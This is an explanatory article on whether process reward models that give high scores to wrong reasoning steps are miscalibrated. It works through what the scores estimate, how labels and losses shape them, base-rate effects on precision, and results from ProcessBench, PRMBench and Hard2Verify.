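# Do confident scores on wrong reasoning steps show that learned verifiers are miscalibrated?

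## What does a step verifier's score mean?

Large language models solve mathematical and other many-step problems by writing out their reasoning in steps before giving an answer. A step verifier is a second model trained to score those steps. The main kind, the process reward model (PRM), gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1, based on that step and everything before it. Developers use the scores to choose among solutions and to train the model that writes them, known as the generator. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that PRMs of several designs often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. Whether such scores are miscalibrated, meaning that they don't match the frequencies they seem to represent, depends on what they are supposed to estimate, and PRM developers disagree about that.

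Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, a benchmark for PRMs, print a sixteen-step solution that makes the difficulty concrete. The task is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The opening steps correctly bring this down to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). Step 8 then proposes the formula for a sum of sines, although the expression is a product. The detour lasts until step 14, which drops it as no help, and step 15 gives the answer, 1/8, without deriving it. The answer happens to be right. (For most of the benchmark, this kind of case included, GPT-4o planted the errors in solutions that were originally correct.) Two openly released PRMs scored the solution as follows, with their scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

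| Step | Content | Benchmark's label | ReasonEval-7B | Math-Shepherd-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reduces the product to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8) | correct | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 8 | Proposes the formula for a sum of sines | wrong | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 12 | Evaluates that sum incorrectly | wrong | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 15 | States that the product is 1/8 | wrong | 0.06 | 0.36 |

ReasonEval-7B scored the incorrect step 8 higher than the valid reduction at step 6, and both PRMs gave their lowest score to step 15, which contains the correct answer. The score of 0.74 for step 8 is a serious error if it means the probability that the step is valid, but less of one if it means the probability that the solution will still reach the correct answer, which it did.

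### Kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study comparing ORMs with PRMs, trained ORMs to predict whether the final answer was correct and used the prediction at the last token (a word or piece of a word) as the score. An ORM also produces a number at every earlier token, but those numbers may mean little. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested ordinary reward models, which learn only from the last token, on pairs of responses. The models scored the better response higher 84% to 94% of the time when given complete responses, but 48% to 60% of the time when given only the first halves. In the case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), ORM scores also fluctuate with little relation to whether the intermediate steps are correct.

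Most PRMs are language models in which a small classifier, called a scoring head, replaces the part that predicts the next word. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) inserts a special marker after each step and passes the model's internal state at that marker through a two-layer network, which outputs two numbers, a for "correct" and b for "incorrect". The step's score is the softmax value for "correct", eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word-predicting part and applies the same formula to its values for the tokens Yes and No. Both methods score every step in one pass over the solution, and because the model reads from left to right, a step's score cannot depend on anything after it.

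Generative verifiers write a critique of the solution and then a verdict. They include ThinkPRM and GenPRM, both among the models that Agrawal and colleagues compare, and any general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. To get a score, the usual pipeline, as Gadetsky and colleagues describe it, parses the text of the verdict into a label, which gives only 0 or 1. One can instead read the probability that the model assigns to the verdict's token, or ask the model to write a number. For the sixteen-step solution above, the numbers that GPT-4o and a Gemini model wrote were all 100, 50, 0, −50 or −100, so a written "100" is hardly the same kind of score as a 0.99 from a scoring head.

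### Step correctness and success probability

Write x for the problem, s₁, s₂, … for the steps, and pₜ for the verifier's score after step t. The problem and the steps up to and including t make up the prefix. The score may then be an estimate of either of two quantities:

- *Step correctness*, zₜ, is 1 if step sₜ is valid given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 if it is not.
- *Success probability*, qₜ = Pr(correct final answer | x, s₁, …, sₜ), is the chance that a named generator, continuing from the prefix, reaches the correct final answer.

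*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name "PRM" for models of step correctness and calls models of success probability "value models". Not all researchers have adopted this convention. Gadetsky and colleagues define their score as an estimate of zₜ and note in a footnote that other papers mean qₜ. Li and colleagues, writing in the same year, mean qₜ.

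The text and a standard of validity determine whether a step is correct (zₜ), so a score of 0.8 for correctness can only express the verifier's uncertainty. The success probability qₜ can itself be 0.8, in which case a verifier with perfect knowledge of the generator would still output 0.8. It also depends on the generator, so switching to a stronger model changes qₜ but not zₜ. Nikulkov, who wants every intermediate score to be an expected final reward, concedes that such a score does not capture "intrinsic prefix quality".

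Two problems in the appendix to Lightman and colleagues' paper show how far apart the quantities can lie. One asks for the average mark of a class in which 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The generator, built on GPT-4, solves it in 93.5% of attempts. In one attempt it rewrites the total, 80·20 + 90·8 + 100·2, as 80·21 + 90·8 + 100, which is false, so step correctness is 0. The success probability depends on how often the generator, going on from there, would return to the original figures. If six continuations in eight did so, qₜ would be about 0.75. (In the printed attempt it did not, and the answer came out as 83.33 instead of 84.)

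The other problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the same generator solves about once in a thousand attempts. One successful solution opens with the remark that 100° is not a special angle and that some trigonometric identities will be needed. The remark is correct, so zₜ = 1, but it hardly advances the solution, so qₜ is presumably still near 0.001. A PRM score close to zero would be badly wrong as an estimate of the step's validity but about right as an estimate of the generator's chance of success.

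### What the training labels teach

A PRM's training labels are a better guide than its name to what it estimates. These labels come mainly from human annotators, sampled continuations, or a judge model.

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels from people for their dataset, PRM800K. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. The researchers then counted neutral steps as positive, so their PRM learns something close to step correctness. Other labelling instructions mix step correctness with whether the solution can still succeed. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts a rule from Uesato and colleagues under which annotators look for the first step that either contains incorrect reasoning or makes the correct solution unreachable unless someone revises that step.

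Labeling steps with sampled continuations, or rollouts, requires a known final answer but no human marking. In the procedure associated with the Math-Shepherd dataset, a "completer" model finishes the solution from step t several times. If K of N rollouts reach the right answer, K/N is an estimate of qₜ, and a wrong step gets a good label whenever the completer recovers from it. Zhang and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step and used them to make a soft label, equal to K/8, and a hard label, equal to 1 if any of the eight succeeded. Because the labels depend on which model completes the solution, *Athena* (2025) checks those from a weak completer against those from a strong one. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a variant that labels most steps by relative progress, so that its PRM learns something about whether a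 step helped.

A judge model reads the solution and labels each step directly. A verifier trained on these labels learns to predict whether the judge would mark a step correct. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for answering questions with a search tool, took its labels from the model QwQ-32B. The research team annotated 50 solutions by hand, and 84% of the step labels matched QwQ-32B's. A proof checker can also label steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) counts a step as correct if its translation into the formal language Lean passes the checker. This test is strict, but it can still mislabel steps. One step used the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ and failed because the translation misnamed a library lemma.

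Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on human, judge and rollout labels. They tested how well each PRM found errors on ProcessBench, a set of solutions labelled with the position of the first error, if any. The F1 score, which balances catching errors against recognizing error-free solutions, was 56.5 with human labels, 46.5 with judge labels and 40.1 with rollout labels, although the human-labelled dataset was less than a third the size of the others. The order reversed when the PRMs had to pick a solution with the right final answer from eight candidates. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. These gaps are small, and the human labels covered different problems. Still, we would expect this reversal if PRMs learn to predict the chance of reaching the right answer from rollout labels and to judge whether a step is correct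 from human labels.

Whatever the source, the usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss. For a score p and a label y it is

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

On a step labelled wrong (y = 0), the loss is 1.35 for a score of 0.74 and 4.6 for a score of 0.99, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the model must give the same score p to a group of steps, a share f of which are labelled correct. Their average loss is −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives p = f. This is why a PRM's score can be read as a probability, but it is the probability that a step is labelled correct, which can differ from the probability that it is correct. With soft rollout labels, the best possible score is qₜ. With the hard "any of eight" rule, it is the chance that at least one rollout in eight succeeds, 1 − (1 − qₜ)⁸. Under that rule, a perfectly trained PRM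 should give a score of 0.94 to a prefix from which the generator fails seven times in ten.

Some losses don't tie a step's score to a probability at all. Agrawal and colleagues train on pairs of a correct and an incorrect next step for the same prefix, with the loss −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so it trains the verifier to rank the correct step higher without determining what frequency, if any, a score of 0.74 should match.

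### Why labelling often stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step, for practical reasons. This kept the labelling affordable and made the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner, because the step labels for a wrong solution then add only the location of the first mistake. A deeper problem is that a later step may follow validly from a false one, and it is unclear whether to call it correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, respond by labelling prefixes instead of steps, because once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after the first one labelled incorrect. A PRM trained on such data never had a target for those steps, so its scores on them are extrapolation.

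Other papers also label steps after the first error, but they do so in different ways. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts every later step as incorrect in its evaluation. Song and colleagues label later steps one by one, and in the cosine solution step 16 is correct again. Their labels there also depend heavily on the standard used, since step 9 states a true trigonometric identity but counts as wrong because it belongs to the detour. Success probability needs no convention for labeling steps after an error, since it can fall and rise again. Nikulkov gives a small example, a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 where 8 should be. His model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers come out right.

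Even the location of the first error can depend on convention. The labels in *LeanPRM* mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Between 532 and 1,332 training updates, the number of flags that the *LeanPRM* verifier raised before the reference error grew from 158 to 379. The paper attributes most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in labeling, but does not test that explanation.

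### From step scores to a score for the solution

Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If pₜ is the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps are right, then by the chain rule of probability, the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ is the probability that the solution contains no error, even if errors are not independent. Stopping at the first error produces conditional scores of this kind. Gadetsky and colleagues use the same arithmetic to locate mistakes. The probability that the first error falls at step j is (1 − pⱼ) times the product of the scores before it.

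Taking the minimum instead assumes that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. This also treats scores as measures of step correctness, but it relies on them less, since only the lowest one counts. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice made little difference, with the product solving 78.2% of problems and the minimum 77.6%. They note that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Suppose one solution has ten steps, each scored 0.9, and another has four, scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95. The products are 0.35 and 0.43, so the short solution ranks higher despite its doubtful step. The minimums are 0.9 and 0.5, so the long solution ranks higher under that method.

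Neither the product nor the minimum suits success probabilities. Each qₜ already accounts for everything that may go wrong later, so multiplying them counts the same risk more than once. If a solution's success probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, it has reached the right answer, but their product is 0.135. The last score is the natural choice, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did clearly better than the product or minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, but worse for those trained on human or judge labels. They add that a PRM used this way has moved away from its purpose. At the last step, the success probability is the chance that the final answer is correct, which is what an ORM estimates.

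It is hard to tell from answers alone how much the rule matters in practice. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length, on pools of 32 solutions scored by one of the Qwen team's PRMs. The two rules picked different solutions for 216 of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, but the number of correct answers was nearly the same, at 372 and 369.

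Developers use the scores in several ways. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. In guided search, the verifier's scores are used to prune unfinished solutions; the test-generation system mentioned above keeps the three highest-scoring paths at each step. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, as in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), where the generator receives a bonus or a penalty based on a generative PRM's assessment of each stretch of reasoning in a correct solution. The scores can also help choose what people review. Lightman and colleagues sent their labellers the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rated highest, since it must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Best-of-N only requires the scores to rank the candidates correctly, but a person who checks only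 the steps below some cutoff, and trusts the rest, relies on the scores' actual values.

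## Does a high score on a wrong step prove miscalibration?

A person who trusts every step above a cutoff needs the verifier to be calibrated. A verifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(step correct | score = s) = s.

If a verifier is calibrated, 70% of the steps it scores 0.7 should be correct, as should 95% of the steps it scores 0.95. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for software-engineering agents, applies the same definition to whole attempts at a task, so 70% of attempts scored 0.7 should succeed.

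Calibration depends on how often steps with a given score are correct. A report that a verifier is "confident on wrong steps" instead describes the fraction of wrong steps that received high scores, P(high score | step wrong). Either quantity can be large while the other is small.

If a perfectly calibrated verifier gives 1,000 steps a score of 0.95, 50 of them will be wrong. If none were wrong, the verifier would be miscalibrated, because it should have scored those steps 1. So a calibrated verifier that gives high scores below 1 must give some of them to wrong steps. The existence of such steps can't count against its calibration, although their number might.

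### The Qwen verifier on PRMBench

The main example in Agrawal and colleagues' paper is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. On PRMBench, it accepts 69.34% of the wrong steps, meaning it scores them above its cutoff. But it also accepts 95.36% of the correct steps, and 89.40% of the steps it accepts are correct.

Bayes' theorem connects these figures. Write π for the base rate (the share of all steps that are correct), T for the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and F for the share of wrong steps that it accepts, which is the false-positive rate. The precision, or share of accepted steps that are correct, is

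precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Putting in the three published figures and solving for the base rate gives π/(1 − π) = (0.894/0.106) × (0.6934/0.9536) ≈ 6.13, so about 86% of the steps must be correct. The benchmark's own statistics roughly agree. Song and colleagues report an average of 13.4 steps per solution, of which 2.1 are wrong, and that makes 84% correct. (At 84% the precision would be 88%. The published rates don't fit together perfectly in any case, since the shares of correct steps accepted and rejected add up to 99.63%.)

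In a batch of 1,000 such steps, about 860 are correct and 140 are wrong. The PRM accepts 820 of the correct steps and 97 of the wrong ones. Although it accepts most of the wrong steps, only about one in ten accepted steps is wrong, because most steps in the batch are correct.

The acceptance rates don't show whether this PRM is calibrated, because they leave out how high the accepted steps scored. Calibration requires an average score of 0.89 on those steps, so an average of 0.99 would mean the PRM is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated verifier could have the same acceptance rates. Suppose it gives a score of 0.894 to each of the 917 steps it accepts and 0.48 to each of the 83 it rejects, 40 of which are correct. Each score matches the fraction of steps in its group that are correct, and with a cutoff of 0.5 this verifier accepts 69% of wrong steps.

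### A different mix of steps

The reassuring 89% belongs to PRMBench as much as to the PRM. If the acceptance rates stay the same and the base rate changes, the formula gives the following results for 1,000 steps:

| Steps that are correct | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 820 | 97 | 89% |
| 50% | 477 | 347 | 58% |
| 20% | 191 | 555 | 26% |

In the last row about three accepted steps in four are wrong, although the false-positive rate is still 69%.

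The meaning of each score also shifts with the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 that the step is correct, is calibrated when 86% of steps are correct. The odds before seeing the score are about 6.1 to 1, so the score multiplies them by about 3.1. At a base rate of 50%, the same evidence gives odds of 3.1 to 1, or a probability of 76%, and at 20% it gives 44%. Reading 0.95 as 95% at these lower base rates would greatly overstate the probability that the step is correct, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

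The base rate also determines how much a lower false-positive rate improves precision. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM with their pairwise method and cut its false-positive rate from 69% to 47%. Precision on PRMBench rose only from 89.4% to 91.9%, because most accepted steps were already correct. If 20% of steps were correct, the same acceptance rates for correct and incorrect steps would give a precision of 26% before retraining and 32% after.

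*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a case from another field in which one detector's precision was measured on three pools of data. Precision was 100% and 91% in the two pools where the detector's target was common, but 18.3% in the third, where only 10.5% of the items were genuine. The average from the first two pools, 95.5%, would therefore have been a poor estimate for the third. Bayes' formula, with the third pool's base rate, predicted 17.7%.

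The formula did well there partly because it used the third pool's own rate of true detections. The table above makes a stronger assumption, that T and F stay fixed when the material changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when a judge model's error rates are measured on one model's outputs and reused for another's. Even moderate differences in the judge's behaviour between the two distorted the accuracy estimates, and distorted comparisons between models even more. Hard problems may well bring subtler mistakes as well as more of them, and F would then rise too. The 26% therefore illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast for the Qwen PRM on hard problems.

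Afrin and Shihab (2026) conclude in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration is "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". They also prove that labelled examples from one task and unlabelled examples from another can't guarantee calibration on the second task without further assumptions. Two collections of answers can look the same to a judge and receive the same scores, even though the answers in one are correct more often. Any rule for adjusting the scores has to treat both collections alike, so for some such pairs its calibration error will be at least 0.25 on one of them.

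A claim that a verifier is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks on which this holds. Knowing how much the base rate differs between tasks doesn't solve this problem. In Afrin and Shihab's tests of language-model judges on eight kinds of task, the difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly correlated with how badly an adjustment fitted on one failed on the other (correlation 0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55).

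### Calibration without discrimination

A verifier could be calibrated on PRMBench simply by giving every step a score of 0.86, because 86% of the steps are correct. But it would be useless, because its scores wouldn't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether PRM scores match success probabilities, warns that the usual binned measures of calibration error fall to zero for such a constant score.

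A constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct steps from wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that separates the steps perfectly has an AUROC of 1. On PRMBench, an acceptance from the Qwen PRM provides little information, since it raises the probability that a step is correct only from 86% to 89%. A rejection is more informative, raising the probability that a step is wrong from 14% to about 52%.

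A verifier can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Replacing each of its scores s with 0.9 + 0.1s keeps every step's rank, so AUROC doesn't change, but every wrong step now scores at least 0.9. Afrin and Shihab state the general rule that no strictly increasing change to the scores affects AUROC. Good ranking is therefore no evidence of calibration, though it is enough for best-of-N selection and guided search. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a correct step that scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong alternative that scores 0.80. This is nearly a success for a search procedure choosing between them, but a person who sees only the wrong step and trusts anything above 0.75 will accept it.

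For a calibrated verifier one can work out how high wrong steps should score on average. A step with score p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average score among wrong steps is E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − π), where E denotes the average over all steps. The same reasoning gives E[p²] / π for correct steps. Subtracting,

average score of correct steps − average score of wrong steps = Var(p) / (π(1 − π)),

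where Var(p) is the variance of the scores. If the scores hardly vary, wrong steps score almost as high as correct ones, and both averages lie close to the base rate. The invented verifier above, with its two scores of 0.894 and 0.48, gives wrong steps an average of 0.77 and correct steps 0.87. On a benchmark where most steps are correct, high average scores for wrong steps are what one would see from a verifier that is calibrated but discriminates weakly.

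Sometimes the problem is the cutoff instead. Suppose that accepting a wrong step does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. If the scores are calibrated, accepting a step with score p does less expected harm than rejecting it only if 9(1 − p) < p, that is, if p is above 0.9. A cutoff of 0.5 is appropriate only when the two mistakes are equally harmful, and with it even a calibrated verifier will pass steps that are barely more likely to be right than wrong. Raising the cutoff helps if the verifier gives safer steps higher scores than riskier ones among those it currently accepts. The verifier with two scores doesn't, and at a cutoff of 0.9 it would reject everything.

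### What would show miscalibration

The direct test is to collect steps that received a given score, label them, and count the errors. If the verifier is calibrated, about 50 of 1,000 steps scored 0.95 should be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the steps are independent. Eighty wrong steps would be unlikely to occur by chance, though errors in the same solution tend to occur together, which makes the true standard deviation larger than 7. A sample of 40 such steps should contain about two errors, so finding three or four would not show that the verifier is miscalibrated.

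Sometimes a test can do without the exact scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads a solution and outputs the probability that its final answer is correct. They counted how often it was right when its unadjusted score was above 0.9. On mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following questions the figure was between 87% and 94%. On programming problems it was 74% of 487 answers, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 76% of 49. If every score in a group is above 0.9, calibration requires more than 90% of the answers to be correct, so the programming result shows overconfidence whatever the individual scores were. (Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't see the edge case that fails a hidden test.)

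By the same reasoning, the Qwen PRM's figures give little evidence of miscalibration. If its cutoff is 0.5, calibration requires only that more than half of the accepted steps be correct, and 89% are. Counting the errors among steps it scores above 0.9 or 0.95 would be much more informative than its false-positive rate.

Any such count also depends on what "wrong" means. PRMBench labels redundant steps as wrong, although Song and colleagues say that redundancy doesn't affect correctness. The Qwen PRM accepts 96.5% of the steps labeled wrong in that category, and its high scores may be right as estimates of whether those steps are valid. Excluding the categories for redundant and circular reasoning, and weighting the rest by their numbers of wrong steps, lowers the headline false-positive rate modestly, from 69% to about 62%. The labels also contain some noise, since volunteers who checked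 a tenth of the benchmark found a little over 92% of the planted changes to be correct and reasonable.

The difference is larger if the score is meant to be a success probability, as Park and colleagues assume. A PRM's scores could match the generator's success rates but be overconfident about step correctness, or they could be well calibrated for correctness but not match those rates. Anyone claiming that a PRM is miscalibrated therefore has to specify which quantity its scores should estimate, as well as the material it is judged on.

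### Errors that an overseer could have seen coming

Someone overseeing a model needs to catch wrong steps, and on PRMBench the Qwen PRM misses 97 out of 140. The false-positive rate is the right measure for that purpose, and good calibration would not lower it. But low scores on wrong steps can't be a condition of calibration. The only calibrated score for a group made up entirely of wrong steps is 0, so the condition would require a verifier that is never mistaken.

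The objection has more force when the errors cluster in a group that someone could recognise beforehand. Suppose that, of the 1,000 steps scored 0.95 in the earlier example, 800 are routine arithmetic and 200 apply a named theorem. Eight of the arithmetic steps and 42 of the theorem steps are wrong. The total is 50, as calibration requires, but only 79% of the theorem steps are correct. An overseer who can see that a step applies a theorem therefore has good reason to distrust its score, even though the scores pass the overall calibration check.

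PRMBench gives a sense of how much precision can vary between groups. These are the Qwen PRM's results for solutions with five kinds of planted error, with precision calculated from Song and colleagues' acceptance rates and step counts.

| Planted error | Wrong steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 96.5% | 87% |
| Circular reasoning | 83.7% | 75% |
| Missing condition | 81.9% | 83% |
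| Contradiction between steps | 62.4% | 92% |
| Falsehood stated confidently | 39.5% | 95% |

The PRM accepts wrong steps most often in the redundant solutions, but its acceptances are least reliable in the circular ones, where 27% of steps are wrong instead of 13%. If accepted steps score about the same in every row, the PRM can't be calibrated in all of them. An overseer wouldn't know in advance which error a solution contains, so a practical check would have to group steps by things one can observe before judging them, such as the topic, the length of the solution or the model that wrote it.

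The stricter requirement is calibration within groups. For every score s and every group g, it demands

P(step correct | score = s, group = g) = s.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied this condition for groups of people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Its critics had found that Black defendants were more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated high-risk. Its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if scores are calibrated within each group, but the groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, then the groups' average scores must differ among people who will be rearrested, among those who won't, or both.

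The theorem also applies to reasoning steps. Suppose 95% of steps are correct on easy problems and 60% on hard ones. A verifier that can only tell easy problems from hard ones is calibrated on both if it scores every easy step 0.95 and every hard step 0.6. Its wrong steps then average 0.95 on easy problems and 0.6 on hard ones. A better verifier would narrow that gap, but unless it is perfect, it can't give correct steps the same average score on both sets, and wrong steps the same average score on both sets, while staying calibrated. So if a PRM gives wrong steps higher scores on one benchmark than on another, that doesn't show it is worse calibrated there.

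A real judge failed the stricter test on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their judge's scores once, using 1,024 labelled answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and then used the judge to train a small model on mathematics. Across the full set of training problems, the judge's scores were too low by 0.04 to 0.06 on average. In a separate run, they used only the 1,758 problems that the small model had mostly failed before training. The judge's scores in that run averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Checking only the full set would have missed this overconfidence. The judge still separated right answers from wrong ones well in the harder run, with an AUROC of 0.89.

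Multicalibration requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated in every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, since a question can be both medical and unusually long, so checking them one at a time is not enough. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictors of hallucination, safety violations and reward hacking, with prompt topics as one example of the groups. If medicine is on the list, a predicted risk of hallucination should be right on average for medical questions as well as for all questions together.

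Someone still has to think of the groups. For judges that compare two responses, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to avoid this by using a numerical representation of each comparison instead of a list of named groups. Its guarantee limits the remaining bias for any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from that representation, and adding known groups by hand can reduce their error further. The guarantee doesn't cover a group that nobody named and whose errors can't be recovered from the representation.

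## How is confidence on wrong steps measured, and how common is it?

Researchers first collected confident errors because they made good training data. Lightman and colleagues built most of PRM800K from the wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highest. They collected the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM in place of the labellers, a training set made up mostly of such solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as a random sample.

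The selection changed the data a great deal. In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly and 58.6% of steps were correct. In the main phase, with the selection in place, only 13.2% of solutions ended correctly, yet 74.1% of steps were correct. These figures are compatible because labellers in the main phase stopped at the first error, so each wrong solution contributed a run of correct steps and a single wrong one. (In the early phase they had judged several alternatives for each step.)

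PRM800K doesn't show how often a verifier gives wrong steps high scores, because its wrong solutions were included for their high PRM scores. Finding that the same PRM scores them highly would be circular. Lightman and colleagues considered the collection too lopsided to train an outcome reward model on by itself. Estimating how common confident errors are requires solutions chosen without using the verifier's scores.

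### Three benchmarks

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Half the solutions have correct final answers. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution, or marked it error-free. The team consulted up to five annotators per solution and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH.

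A verifier tested on ProcessBench has to identify the first wrong step or classify the solution as error-free. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. A verifier that accepts every step gets every solution with errors wrong, so it scores 0. In the original tests, the F1 score of Skywork-PRM-7B, an openly released PRM, fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to critique the solutions, fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

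The F1 score doesn't show how many wrong steps a verifier accepts, because a verifier can fail on a solution with an error either by missing the error or by flagging the wrong step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate these failures in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. In one of their examples of a missed error, Qwen3-8B accepted the simplification of (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when it should be x + 59. The verdict can also vary from run to run. To study this variation, they had the verifier check each solution 16 times and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted every step.

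PRMBench labels every step, so one can count accepted steps directly. Song and colleagues altered solutions from PRM800K to plant eight kinds of errors. A ninth category consists of alternative correct solutions. Their main measure, the PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for recognizing wrong ones. People scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. Song and colleagues also report accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately, which is more useful here.

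*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the three benchmarks. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads, most of which call for a proof or some other open-ended answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct. They marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or used a result without stating and justifying it properly. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

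### How many wrong steps verifiers accept

The table below gives Agrawal and colleagues' figures for several verifiers on PRMBench, and Song and colleagues' figures for two more. The last column is the precision each verifier would have if 86% of steps were correct, roughly the share on PRMBench.

| Verifier | Released | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
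| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 2024 | 95.0% | 87.0% | 87% |
| ReasonEval-7B | April 2024 | 95.5% | 78.8% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | December 2024 | 89.0% | 50.2% | 92% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | April 2025 | 83.3% | 49.1% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 82.9% | 41.8% | 92% |
| GenPRM-7B | April 2025 | 52.3% | 26.1% | 92% |

ReasonEval-7B rejects only 21.2% of wrong steps. GenPRM-7B rejects 73.9%, which makes it an exception to the leniency that Agrawal and colleagues describe, but it also rejects nearly half of the correct steps, so it isn't clearly better at judging steps. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong steps, is 63.1%. The Qwen PRM discussed above accepts 69% of wrong steps and averages 63.0%, so much of the difference between the two models may be in how strict they are. GPT-4o averages 70.6%, so it distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones better than either.

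Precision hardly varies down the table, and even the best verifiers improve only modestly on the 86% that accepting every step would give.

As with the Qwen PRM, these rates don't show how high the accepted steps scored. Agrawal and colleagues also plot the full distribution of the Qwen PRM's scores on wrong steps, but most comparisons report acceptance at a single cutoff.

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues summarize each of 29 verifiers by its balanced accuracy A, the average of its accuracies on correct and wrong steps, and its balanced F1 score H, their harmonic mean. The two accuracies must then be A + √(A² − AH) and A − √(A² − AH). Taking the larger as the accuracy on correct steps, which fits the leniency that Pandit and colleagues report, gives the following:

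| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 71% |
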